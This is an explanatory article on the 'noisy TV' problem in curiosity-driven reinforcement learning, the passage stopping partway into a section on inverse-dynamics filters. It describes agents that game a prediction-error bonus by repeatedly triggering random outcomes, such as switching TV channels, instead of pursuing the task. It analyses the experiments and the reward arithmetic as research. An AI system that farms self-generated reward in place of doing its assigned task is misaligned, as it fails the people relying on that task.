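# Curiosity-driven agents that create their own novelty through actions with random results

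## What is a curiosity bonus, and what is randomness that an agent controls?

In reinforcement learning, a curiosity bonus is extra reward that a learning program computes for itself when an observation is surprising or new. Researchers add it so that the program explores places where it has not yet earned any reward. The bonus has a well-known weakness when one of the program's own actions has results that no amount of practice makes predictable, such as pressing a button that puts a random picture on a screen. Every press counts as a surprise, so the program can keep collecting the bonus without exploring. This is called couch-potato behaviour, after an imagined agent that keeps switching television channels instead of searching a maze.

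Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (say, an image of the simulated room in front of it) and picks an action. The environment then returns the next observation and a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which in most current work is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training changes the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards count less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the sum.

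The task reward (papers say "extrinsic reward") is the reward that a designer sets for the job itself. It is often sparse, meaning that it is zero at nearly every step. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) compares this situation to hunting for one particular cheese in a huge supermarket, with no feedback on whether the last turn was a good one. An agent may never reach the goal, and then it has no reward to learn from. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated maze of nine rooms where the reward was +1 at the goal and zero everywhere else. An agent trained only on this task reward did not find the goal in any trial. A designer could write a denser reward by hand, with points for each bit of progress, but this takes careful engineering and must be redone for every new environment.

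The alternative is to let the agent generate a second reward from its own experience. Papers call this one intrinsic reward, and it is the curiosity bonus. The standard recipe, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also follow, adds the two together:

r = task reward + β × bonus

The coefficient β sets how much the bonus counts. In a quick trial on five Atari games with sparse scores, Burda and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 and the game score a weight of 1, without tuning either, and the bonus helped in four games. The learning algorithm works on the sum, r, which doesn't show whether a given point came from the goal or from a surprise.

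### Paying for wrong predictions

What should count as surprising? The oldest answer uses a forward model, a second learned component that takes the current observation and the chosen action and predicts the next observation. When the next observation arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction. The size of the error, usually the squared difference, is the prediction-error bonus. The model then trains on what actually happened, so that it should do better next time. (Predicting every pixel of an image is hard, so many versions predict a compressed summary of the observation instead.)

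A forward model tends to be wrong about places where the agent has spent little time, so its error can serve as a measure of novelty. As the agent spends time in a place, the model improves, the bonus fades, and the agent gets more reward by going somewhere else. This often works. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with no task reward, and one version of the prediction-error bonus led to higher game scores than random play in about three quarters of them.

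But this bonus rewards error itself, and as Savinov and Lillicrap point out, visiting unexplored places is only one way of running into errors. Any other way triggers the bonus too, and if those errors never shrink, the bonus never fades. Take γ = 0.99 again, and suppose that some action yields a bonus of 0.01 per step forever, after weighting by β. The discounted sum of these bonuses is 1. The goal worth +1 that lies 100 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.37 at the start, so a permanent bonus a hundredth of its size per step can outweigh it.

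Some curiosity bonuses reward something other than prediction error. Count-based bonuses reward observations the agent has rarely seen. Memory-based bonuses, such as the one proposed in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018), reward observations that are far from anything the agent has stored in memory. Learning-progress bonuses reward improvement in the forward model, regardless of the size of its current error.

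### Two kinds of uncertainty and two sources of noise

If you roll an unfamiliar, possibly loaded die a thousand times, you will know fairly well how often each face comes up, but you still won't know what the next roll will be. Uncertainty about the frequencies is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it. The uncertainty that would remain about the next roll even if you knew the frequencies exactly is irreducible (called aleatoric in the papers), meaning that no further data removes it.

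A curious agent should seek out what it has not yet explored and ignore what is random, but its forward model's error is a single number that mixes the two. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard breakdown of expected prediction error into three parts: noise in the world; bias, which is error that persists because the model is systematically off; and variance, which reflects the model's limited experience so far. Only variance should attract an explorer, but the agent observes only the total, so it can't tell from one large error whether something is unexplored or random.

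In practice, the boundary also depends on the learner. Burda and colleagues note that a world with no true randomness can cause the same problem if the learning algorithm is poor, if the model is too simple for what it has to predict, or if the observation leaves out something that determines what happens next. For example, a shuffled deck of cards is in a fixed order, but a player who sees only the backs can't predict the next card. A better model or a more complete observation could reduce some of these errors, but to the agent as built they look like noise and produce a curiosity bonus in the same way.

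Hou and colleagues distinguish two sources of irreducible uncertainty, which they call state noise and action-triggered noise. State noise is present in the environment whatever the agent does, like static on a screen in the corner of a room. The agent can stop seeing the static by turning away, but the static continues. Action-triggered noise appears when the agent takes a particular action, such as pressing a button that shows a random picture. The room is perfectly predictable until the agent presses the button, so the agent controls when random events occur and how many there are.

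In symbols, Hou and colleagues write the next observation as

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g(s′, a) is the part that follows lawfully from the new state s′ and the action a, and ε is noise that has no structure to learn. Their formula covers both routes. The difference between them lies in what governs ε. With static, ε is there whenever the screen is in view. With the button, ε is zero unless a happens to be the press.

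The two cases differ in where the randomness comes from, not in whether the agent can seek it out, since a policy can also learn to walk up to a screen full of static. This difference matters for the defences that researchers have tried. One obvious way to protect a curious agent is to make it disregard whatever its actions do not affect. That could solve the problem of the static, but it is much less promising for the button, because the agent does cause the picture to change. Mavor-Parker and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing methods based on a forward model's errors either failed when the noise depended on the agent's actions or needed a set of forward models to handle it.

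### An idea from 1990 and an objection from 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, introduced the prediction-error bonus and also raised the objection to it. He recounts in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005) that he first described the bonus in a 1990 technical report. It appeared in a conference volume the next year as *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), and later papers often date both the bonus and the objection to 1991. In 2005 he also conceded that the scheme had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor with a high error would improve.

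*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) raises the objection to the original scheme, which rewards the controller (the part of the system that picks actions) wherever the world model predicts badly. As the model learns from those situations, the reward there is supposed to disappear, and the controller moves on. But in an environment with chance in it, Schmidhuber wrote, the controller "will focus on parts of the environmental dynamics which are inherently unpredictable". The model keeps making mistakes there, so the controller keeps earning reward even though the model can't be expected to improve.

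His remedy was to reward the agent for change in the model's reliability rather than for its error. Nearly two decades later, Schmidhuber (2010) illustrated this in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* with a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds a generator of white noise. If the agent earns reward only when its model improves, the best policy is to open the next unopened red box. If it earned reward for raw error, the blue boxes would keep providing reward indefinitely.

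The 1991 paper also reports an experiment in a small artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly lawful. With the new reward, the model's error on the lawful part fell up to ten times faster than it did under random exploration. This result supports the new reward, but it is weaker evidence for the trap, which the paper predicted by argument. The experiment compared the new reward with random search and included no agent rewarded for raw prediction error, so it did not show an agent caught in the trap.

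### The television

The television image came after the 1991 paper, and it has two versions that are easy to confuse. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes an agent stuck in front of a screen that shows white noise. This is state noise, because the screen shows it whatever the agent does. In the version that Burda and colleagues call the noisy-TV problem, the television changes channel at random when the agent takes an action, which makes it action-triggered noise. Both versions are called "noisy TV", so a claim that a method "solves the noisy-TV problem" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent controlled the television.

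Savinov and colleagues describe the second version most fully. An agent searches a three-dimensional maze for a goal with a large reward. It also has a remote control for a television, and each press shows a random image, for example from a fixed set. An agent that earns its bonus from surprise will tend to stay with the television, because it can't predict the result of any press, and it never finishes searching for the goal.

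Although the set of images is fixed, the effect does not wear off once the agent has seen them all. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the agent still cannot tell which one the next press will bring. If there are ten equally likely channels, the best possible guess is right one time in ten, however long the agent has watched. A bonus for wrong guesses therefore keeps rewarding the agent here after a bonus for unfamiliar pictures has run out, though the two would agree in most of the maze.

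Savinov and colleagues describe the "couch-potato" problem as an agent gratifying itself instantly through actions whose consequences are hard to predict. The agent repeats such an action instead of exploring or doing the task. This description covers both true randomness and lawful effects that the model can't predict. Savinov and colleagues allow that switching TV channels might deserve to be called curious, but they object that it does nothing towards reaching the goal.

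The famous noisy TV began as a thought experiment, which cannot show how strongly a TV would attract an actual agent that also has a goal to find. To test this, Burda and colleagues put a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel.

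## What happened when a curious agent was given a television remote?

The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, but some of them still ended up reaching the goal consistently. Several later accounts mention the slowdown but leave out this eventual success, and describe the agent as changing channels forever.

### The maze without a television

Burda and colleagues built their nine-room maze in Unity, a video-game engine with a toolkit for training agents. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and has four actions: move forward, look 15 degrees left, look 15 degrees right, or do nothing. Turning around takes twelve actions, so an agent that acts at random mostly stays near its starting point. This helps explain why agents trained on the task reward alone never reached the goal.

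Adding a prediction-error bonus changed that. The agents now typically learned to reach the goal every time. ("Typically" is the team's own word, and it leaves room for a failed run or two even before anyone added a television.)

The team tried two versions of the bonus. Both work on a summary of what the agent sees, because predicting raw pixels had gone badly in the team's other tests. At each step the agent receives a small greyscale image, 84 pixels by 84, along with the three images before it. A neural network, φ, turns these into a list of 512 numbers, which researchers call features. The forward model, f, predicts the list that φ will produce from the next view, and the bonus is the squared error:

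bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the agent's view at step t and aₜ is the action it takes.

The two versions differ in where φ comes from. For random features, the team gave the network random weights and never trained it. For inverse-dynamics features, they trained it so that the agent's action can be predicted from the summaries before and after it, which pushes the network to keep whatever the agent's actions affect. Random features never change, so the forward model has a fixed target, but a random network may discard something that matters. Inverse-dynamics features did better in 55% of the Atari games on which the team compared the two, so neither version had a clear lead.

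### Adding the television

The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent a fifth action, which switched the television to a random channel. The goal and its reward did not change. Burda and colleagues wrote that, according to the thought experiment, the television should prove "an irresistible attraction".

The television attracted the agents, or at least got in their way, and learning became drastically slower. But the team added that, given enough time, the agents "do sometimes converge" to collecting the goal reward consistently.

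The team plotted task reward over the course of training for both kinds of features, with and without the television. In the text, they don't quantify how much the television slowed learning, and they don't say how many agents recovered or whether one kind of features helped more than the other. By default, each of their curves averages three runs that differ only in their random starting conditions, with shading for the standard error. That would make twelve runs in all, six with a television.

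An average of three runs is a poor guide to how many agents escaped. Suppose one agent learned to reach the goal every time and the other two never did. The average would be 0.33, with a standard error of 0.33. Three agents that each reached the goal a third of the time would produce the same average with a standard error near zero, but none of them would have learned to reach the goal reliably. The individual runs would show how many agents escaped, but the raw data that Burda and colleagues list with their released code are game scores for a different graph.

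Some of the delay may also have had causes other than unpredictability. With five actions instead of four, an agent acting at random moves forward one time in five rather than one in four, which would slow its exploration a little. More seriously, each channel is new to the agent the first time it appears, and a new picture can earn a bonus even if it arrives on a regular schedule. The team doesn't say how many channels there were. With only a few, this novelty would have worn off early and the random order would have caused most of the delay, but with thousands, the novelty might have lasted much longer. The experiment didn't include a second television that went through its channels in a fixed order, which would have helped to separate the two effects because a good enough forward model could learn the order.

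None of this makes the main result doubtful. The slowdown was drastic, as the argument about random results predicts, and one spare action is unlikely to cause that much. It does mean that the experiment is better evidence that a television like this one can seriously disrupt a curious agent than of how strongly randomness attracts one.

Burda and colleagues concluded more generally that if the agent is itself the source of randomness in its environment, "it can reward itself without making any actual progress". They said they had not seen this effect in their experiments on games, so they designed an environment to show it. The maze experiment shows that the failure is possible when someone supplies a suitable action. It doesn't show how often ordinary environments contain one, although Savinov and colleagues soon reported a case of their own, in which the agent kept firing a gadget in a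 maze.

### How other people told the story

The best-known image in the public version of the story came from OpenAI, where Burda and Edwards worked. In a later post about a new curiosity bonus, OpenAI compared the agent to a gambler at a slot machine and said that it "sometimes gets trapped by its curiosity". The word "sometimes" fits what happened in the maze, but the post describes a television "playing random channels" without mentioning that the agent could change them. A reader would probably picture a screen that changes by itself.

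The slot machine is a better match for the experiment than that description, because a gambler has to pull the lever, just as the agent has to change the channel. But a slot machine usually pays nothing, and the gambler keeps playing in the hope of a rare win. The agent is rewarded for the wrong prediction itself, and nearly every change of channel produces one.

Other accounts also left out the remote control. GamesBeat, a news site about video games, repeated the slot-machine line and described the problem as an agent looking for patterns in random data such as television static. Even *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind OpenAI's post, described the noisy TV as a thought experiment about white noise or a coin flip. These are all sources of randomness, but static is state noise, whereas the maze experiment had tested noise that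 the agent triggers with an action.

The claim that the agent never stops watching TV came from a paper by Savinov and colleagues. In the introduction, they fairly wrote that the agent "would be drawn to the TV" instead of looking for the goal, and that Burda's team had observed this. But when they return to the maze experiment later in the paper, they write that "the agent learns to switch channels forever". Burda's team had not reported this, and some of their agents had learned to reach the goal.

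Savinov and Lillicrap used the same word in a post for general readers, and likened the behaviour to procrastination. They wrote that the agent "would eventually stay in front of the TV forever". Here they were predicting the outcome of a thought experiment rather than reporting a result. But they used the thought experiment to explain why Burda's team had found a danger in rewarding surprise, so a reader could easily think that the maze had confirmed the whole prediction.

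When the study came out, The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018) opened with a joke that a curious robot will just watch television and play games. The news site Quartz reported that the stream of new images made the television "irresistible", a word Burda's team had used for the idea before testing it. Harri Edwards, one of the study's lead authors, told Quartz that the agent could sometimes leave the television, but only when its surroundings somehow seemed more interesting than whatever was on next.

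### Did the agents stay at the television?

"Forever" could mean that an agent stays at the television for the rest of one episode (one attempt at the maze), or that it keeps doing so however many more episodes it trains for. An agent could waste whole episodes on the television early in training and still recover, walking to the goal in nearly all of the later ones. A designer deciding whether to wait needs to know whether the agent will ever stop, and the runs that recovered are counterexamples to the claim that it never does.

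The runs that didn't recover show only that those agents had not learned to reach the goal consistently by the time training stopped. Some may have been permanently stuck, and others may have needed more training. No experiment of finite length can tell these apart by itself. Showing that an agent is permanently stuck would also take an argument about the rewards, to establish that the television will always be worth more to the agent than anything else it could do.

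The retellings also describe behavior that the team didn't measure. The published comparison tracks the reward from the goal, not how often the agents changed the channel or how long they spent in front of the screen. An agent might stop at the television and still reach the goal in every episode, and an agent that never reaches the goal might have failed for some reason other than changing channels. The sharp difference between the mazes with and without a television makes channel changing the much more likely explanation for most of the failures, but the reward curve alone can't confirm it for any particular agent.

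Burda and colleagues don't explain how the successful agents got away from the television. Edwards's remark to Quartz suggests that an unfamiliar part of the maze might briefly offer a larger bonus than the next channel. Chance could also help, since even an agent that strongly favours changing the channel will sometimes do something else. If it then happens to reach the goal, it receives the +1 reward for the first time, and the algorithm can learn from that as well as from surprise.

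The training set-up helped the agent learn from such accidents. The team ran 32 copies of the maze in parallel and collected 512 steps from each before updating the agent, or 16,384 steps per update. In most of their other experiments, they collected only 128 steps per copy. They also trained on each batch of maze data eight times, more than in their other experiments. They chose both settings so that the agent would learn quickly from the sparse goal reward once it found it. These choices suit a maze with a single reward, but they also made the agent more likely to recover.

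The weight on the bonus must matter too, because the larger the bonus is relative to the +1 at the goal, the more the agent gives up by walking away from the screen. The team gives its weights for the Atari games but not for the maze. Perhaps no agent would have recovered if the weight had been heavier. With a much lighter weight, the television might have distracted the agent only a little, but the bonus might also have done little to get it out of the first room. A curious agent that recovered from the television still did better than the agents with no bonus, which failed even in the maze without a television.

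All of this applies to agents that had a goal reward to find, but Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone. Their project page has videos of these agents in all 54 of the study's environments, including the maze with the television. The post by Savinov and Lillicrap shows a clip, adapted from a video by Burda's co-author Deepak Pathak, of an agent that "gets stuck when it encounters TV". If the clip comes from that collection, the agent was trained without a reward for any task, so it was not neglecting one. Only a bigger surprise elsewhere in the maze could draw such an agent away from the screen, and those surprises become rarer as the forward model improves.

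## Why does an action with random results keep paying?

An agent at the television never stops receiving a prediction-error bonus, because practice can't make random results predictable. For a simple device, a short calculation gives the exact remaining bonus.

Suppose a room contains a button and a screen. Each press shows one of K pictures, all equally likely regardless of earlier presses. The forward model receives the current view of the room and the action "press", and neither helps it predict which picture will come next.

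### What a perfect model still gets wrong

In its general form, the bonus that Burda and colleagues used is the surprisal of the next observation:

bonus = −log p(next observation | observation, action)

Here p is the probability that the forward model assigned to the outcome that occurred. The reward is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. With natural logarithms, the reward is measured in nats.

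Write P for the true probability of each outcome and Q for the model's. Over many presses, the average bonus is −Σ P log Q, which splits into two parts:

−Σ P log Q = −Σ P log P + Σ P log(P/Q)

The first part is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. It does not depend on Q, so training the model cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model Q is from the true distribution P. It is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. Even with a perfect model, the expected bonus therefore equals the entropy.

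A perfect model of the button gives each of the K pictures a probability of 1/K, so the bonus is −ln(1/K), or ln K, whichever picture appears. That is 1.10 nats for three pictures, 2.30 for ten and 3.40 for thirty. The agent gets the same bonus on the thousandth press as on the first.

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a bonus equal to the second part alone, which would vanish once the model had learned everything. Computing that part requires the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't have. One of their two solutions was to approximate it with the whole sum, and they pointed out that an agent with a perfect model would then have an incentive to seek the noisiest transitions. Likewise, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that even infinite experience lowers prediction-error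 bonuses in general only as far as the entropy.

Many agents, including those in the television maze, use squared error instead. Their forward model outputs a single prediction f, a list of numbers, rather than a probability for each outcome. Let z be the list that describes the picture that actually appears, and let μ be the average of z over many presses. Then

E‖f − z‖² = ‖f − μ‖² + E‖z − μ‖²

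where E means the average over presses. Training can remove the first term by moving f to μ. The second term is the variance of the outcome, and it does not contain f at all. (It is the "noise" in the three-part breakdown that Mavor-Parker and colleagues use. What they call variance concerns the model.)

To put numbers on this, give each picture its own unit vector: a list of K numbers with a 1 in that picture's place and 0 everywhere else. With ten pictures, the best prediction is 0.1 in every place. Whichever picture appears, the prediction is off by 0.9 in one place, which adds 0.81 to the squared error, and by 0.1 in the nine others, which add 0.01 each. The total is 0.90. For any K, the same sum gives

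(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K² = 1 − 1/K

or 0.67, 0.90 and 0.97 for three, ten and thirty pictures.

The best prediction is a faint blend of all ten pictures, which never matches the one that appears. A model that always predicted the same picture would do worse. It would be exactly right one time in ten and have a squared error of 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.8. Training such a model would halve its bonus but could not reduce it further.

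Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested a similar situation with a prediction task in which no agent chose actions. After a handwritten 0, their network had to predict the same image again. After a handwritten 1, it had to predict an image of a random digit from 2 to 9. The network could not reduce its error on the random digits, so a squared-error bonus stayed much larger for the 1s than for the 0s.

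With unit vectors, the leftover squared error can't exceed 1, but other ways of describing a picture allow a larger error. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) simulated a grid in which every cell in one half showed 200 random binary pixels, redrawn at each visit. Each pixel has a variance of ¼, so the variances add up to 50. The bonus was the unsquared distance between the prediction and the picture, so even the best prediction left an error of √50, or about 7.07. The other half showed fixed patterns that the model could learn. An agent rewarded only for raw error had almost stopped visiting that half by step 15,000 of 35,000, and at the end its model predicted the fixed patterns no better than an untrained one. The noise depended on where the agent stood, so the experiment shows that a permanent error attracts an agent but doesn't test what a button adds.

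### Pressing the button or walking to the goal

Unlike the button, an unfamiliar corridor that always looks the same gives the agent a limited bonus. If the first visit produces an error of 0.9, as every press does with ten pictures, and each later visit produces half the error of the one before, the corridor's total bonus is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, which never exceeds 1.8. Two presses give the agent that much. A building with twenty such corridors gives at most 36, the same as forty presses.

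Early in training, exploring the corridors can earn as much reward as pressing the button, or more if the prediction errors on first visits are larger. Pressing the button earns more later because it still produces reward when the corridors no longer do.

Whether it also beats the task depends on discounting and on β, the weight on the bonus. With ten pictures and a discount factor of 0.99, pressing forever is worth

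0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.99² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90

units of bonus, or 90β after weighting. The other plan is to walk to a goal that pays a single task reward of 1, lies 100 steps away and offers no bonus on the way. That plan is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Pressing wins once 90β exceeds this, which happens at a β of about 0.004.

| Equally likely pictures | Leftover squared error | Leftover surprisal (nats) | Break-even β, squared error | Break-even β, surprisal |
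|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0073 | 0.0053 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.0055 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.0041 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 3.40 | 0.0038 | 0.0011 |

Even a coin flip, with only two outcomes, can outweigh the goal when the curiosity bonus has a weight below 0.01. Beyond about ten pictures, adding more barely changes the squared-error bonus, but surprisal keeps growing.

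Pressing for a while and then leaving never beats both pressing forever and leaving now. The value of pressing n times and then leaving is a weighted average of the values of those two plans, so one of them is always at least as good. If staying is better now, it will be better by the same amount after the next press.

Changing the discount factor doesn't make the agent prefer the goal either. Lowering it makes the distant goal nearly worthless, and raising it makes the endless bonuses worth more. For a single reward 100 steps away, the goal compares best with the bonuses at a discount factor of almost exactly 0.99.

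### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest simplification behind the threshold of 0.004 is that the agent already knows about the goal and could walk straight to it. An agent that has never reached the goal has no task reward to weigh against pressing the button, so any positive β makes pressing the better plan.

The agent also receives the goal's reward only once in this example, and nothing follows it. If the agent could resume pressing after reaching the goal, or start again and collect the reward repeatedly, the break-even β would rise to about 0.0064. Ending each attempt after 500 steps would make little difference, because the first 500 presses account for 89.4 of the 90 units.

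Bonuses on the way to the goal make more difference. Suppose that each of the 100 steps earns 0.9 on the first trip and that this bonus halves with each later trip. The break-even β is then about 0.011 for the first trip and 0.006 for the second, and it falls towards 0.004 as the route becomes familiar. With β at 0.008, only the first trip would be worth making, so an agent could reach the goal early in training and then stop seeking it.

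These thresholds don't carry over directly to published experiments. Burda and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 in their Atari trial, which looks high by comparison, but they also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its discounted sums varied. This rescaling changes the corridor and button bonuses by the same factor, so it shifts the break-even point against the task reward without making the corridor more attractive relative to the button.

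Achiam and Sastry doubted that noise-seeking would matter much in practice. They argued that a bonus is most useful long before the model is complete, so an agent should not seek noise if it finds the task reward before randomness is the only remaining source of surprise. Their surprisal bonus did well on a set of simulated control tasks, but those tasks had deterministic dynamics and so contained no noise to seek.

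In the button example, when β is above the break-even point, an agent that knows exactly where the goal is still earns more by pressing, so finding the goal first doesn't seem to be enough. The size of the bonus matters more. Achiam and Sastry had a safeguard here that they don't mention in their argument. They limited the average weighted bonus to a small value, 0.001 per step in most of the control tasks. At a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of 0.001 per step is worth only 0.1, well below the goal's 0.37.

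Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, argue that lowering the bonus's weight until the bad behaviour stops may make the bonus less useful, and doesn't in general guarantee the best policy for the task. The right weight also depends on how far away the goal is. The break-even β falls from 0.004 for a goal 100 steps away to about 0.0005 for one 300 steps away. A designer would need to know this distance in advance, but in many tasks the agent is exploring in order to find the goal.

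### What control adds

Nearly all of this arithmetic would also apply to an agent in front of a screen of static. A button strengthens the incentive in several ways. The simplest is that the agent may not have to travel to use it. If the static is 100 steps away, a bonus of 90 units on arrival is worth only about 33 at the start, after discounting. A remote control that works anywhere is worth the full 90 at every point in the maze, including halfway to the goal.

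The agent also controls how often it gets random results. It can press a button at every step instead of waiting for a random event, and the supply of new results never runs out.

The agent also learns to press faster than it learns to reach the goal. The usual algorithms make an action more likely when more reward than expected follows it. The bonus for a press arrives at the next step, so there is little doubt about which action produced it. When the agent reaches the goal by luck, a single reward follows a hundred or more actions, many of them detours, and the algorithm needs many such walks to separate the useful turns from the rest.

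The agent also gets far more examples of pressing the button than of reaching the goal. In the television maze, an untrained agent choosing evenly among the five actions would change the channel about 3,300 times in the 16,384 steps before its first update, and would very likely never reach the goal in that time. As the agent presses the button more often, it tries other actions less, so it has fewer chances to find something that might be better.

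Jarrett and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of control by testing an agent on the same kind of noise with and without control over it. The agent explored a small maze with no task reward, earning a bonus for errors in predicting a learned summary of what it saw. In one version of the maze, a layer of random pixels covered its view on a quarter of the steps, whatever it did. In another, the layer appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. The uncontrolled noise already hurt exploration badly, because it swamped the prediction errors from unfamiliar places. When the agent could produce the noise itself, they report, it was "instantly trapped" and chose the do-nothing action endlessly. They ran each version only three times.

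Other comparisons give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Hou and colleagues put a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room of a three-room maze, and in a separate version they replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever it stayed idle. The existing methods they tested covered less of the maze with either kind of noise, and the photographs reduced coverage more. But a photograph replaced the whole view, while the wall was confined to one room, so the difference may be partly due to the amount of noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a grid of rooms and gave the agent an action whose only effect was to fill about half of the next observation with random values. An agent with a squared-error bonus then visited far fewer places than it did without the noise, but they did not test uncontrolled noise in that environment.

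### A bonus that depends on the action

In Jarrett and colleagues' maze, the noise that came and went by itself added the same expected bonus whatever the agent did. Such a bonus can make learning harder by obscuring useful signals, but it doesn't favor any action over another. Noise that the agent produces on demand adds a bonus only to the action that produces it, so it favors that action.

Designers can exploit this difference to add a reward that doesn't change which policy is best. The standard method, potential-based shaping, dates from 1999. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and pays the agent

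γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum, the score that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against the score that it pays on leaving. All that remains is −Φ of the state where it started, which is the same for every plan. (Tasks that end need an extra condition on the final state.) An agent that stood still and pressed a button forever would collect (γ − 1)Φ(s) at each step, and these payments also add up to −Φ(s). It would gain nothing over an agent that walked away.

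A curiosity bonus does not cancel this way. The agent computes it from an action and that action's outcome, and no later step subtracts it. In the example, pressing the button forever adds 90β to the value of staying by it, while walking down a familiar corridor adds nothing. The agent can therefore raise its total reward by choosing a different action, without getting closer to the goal or learning anything about the maze.

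Removing the dependence on actions may also make the bonus less useful for exploration. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several existing ways of adding a curiosity bonus without changing the best policy, two of them based on potentials. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and very few rewards, none of these methods did better than the unmodified bonus. This makes sense if a bonus helps exploration by making some actions temporarily worth more than others. Their alternative lets the bonus depend on actions and corrects it only where it would change which action is best for the task. In practice, it has to rely on the agent's learned estimates of what each action is worth, which are unreliable for a goal the agent has never reached.

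### The same effect without randomness

Like the shuffled deck of cards, the button doesn't have to be truly random. Suppose it shows the ten pictures in a fixed order, and after each one the screen stays dark until that picture is no longer part of the model's input. Each picture determines the next, but the model's input before every press is the same dark screen. In its data, each picture follows that screen one time in ten. The best prediction is therefore again 0.1 in every place, and the bonus again averages 0.9 for as long as the agent keeps pressing.

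A model that remembered the last picture could learn the order, which would remove this bonus. Memory wouldn't help if the device chose its pictures by a long arithmetic rule, as computers do to generate "random" numbers. The sequence would be fixed, but a small network would probably never learn the rule.

As Bhaskara and Wang point out, limited capacity and training time leave any real network's error somewhat above the true noise floor, so an agent that keeps the same network will go on collecting a bonus for the excess error as well.

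## Why do filters for what the agent controls let this noise through?

One way to stop random results from producing prediction errors is to remove them from what the forward model has to predict. The inverse-dynamics features that some of the maze agents used are meant to do this by keeping what the agent's actions affect and leaving out the rest. They work well against static but poorly when the agent has a remote control, and the way they are trained explains both results.

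### Leaves in a breeze

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, imagine an agent watching leaves move in the wind. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so a bonus for pixel prediction errors stays high, even though the leaves make no difference to the agent. Rewarding learning progress was one known remedy, but they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure that progress, so they instead changed what the forward model has to predict.

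"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" argues that a good summary of the agent's observations should include whatever the agent controls and anything else that can affect it, such as a car with another driver. It should leave out things like moving leaves, which the agent can't control and which don't affect it.

Learning such a summary involves training two networks together. An encoder, φ, turns an observation into a list of 288 numbers. A second network takes the lists from before and after a step, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and predicts which action the agent took in between. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability given to the correct action. The agent already has a record of its actions, so nobody needs to label data.

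When the agent turns left, the walls shift to the right in its view, so φ has to encode where the walls are. The leaves flutter the same way whether the agent turns or stands still, so they give no clue to the action and φ can omit them. Because the forward model only has to predict the summaries, leaves that φ omits can't add to its error or to the bonus.

Training φ to predict actions doesn't reward it for including the leaves, but doesn't penalize it either. Pathak and colleagues' full training objective adds some pressure to drop them, because it also includes the forward model's error, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for predicting the action. The features may also miss important things that the agent can't immediately affect, as Burda and colleagues point out. The other driver's car could be one of them.

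### A test with white noise

Pathak and colleagues tested the filter in VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, starting 270 steps away by the best route. It received a reward of 1 for finding the vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. For the noise test, they replaced a fixed region covering 40% of the agent's view with white noise.

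They report that the agent with inverse-dynamics features achieved a perfect score, although they write more cautiously in the caption to their graph that it "succeeds most of the times". An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse. The two had learned the task at about the same speed without the noise, so the noise very probably caused the difference.

This is good evidence that the features can ignore noise that the agent doesn't affect. The test shows that noise can drown out a useful bonus and that the features prevent this. But the noise filled the same part of the view at every step, and the agent could neither look away from it nor produce more of it, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would seek noise out. Pathak and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their agent would receive no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states. That follows only if the agent's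 actions don't affect the unpredictable part.

### Why the features keep the channel

In the example of the button that shows one of ten random pictures, the agent can either press the button or wait. Nothing else in the room changes, and φ summarises each view separately.

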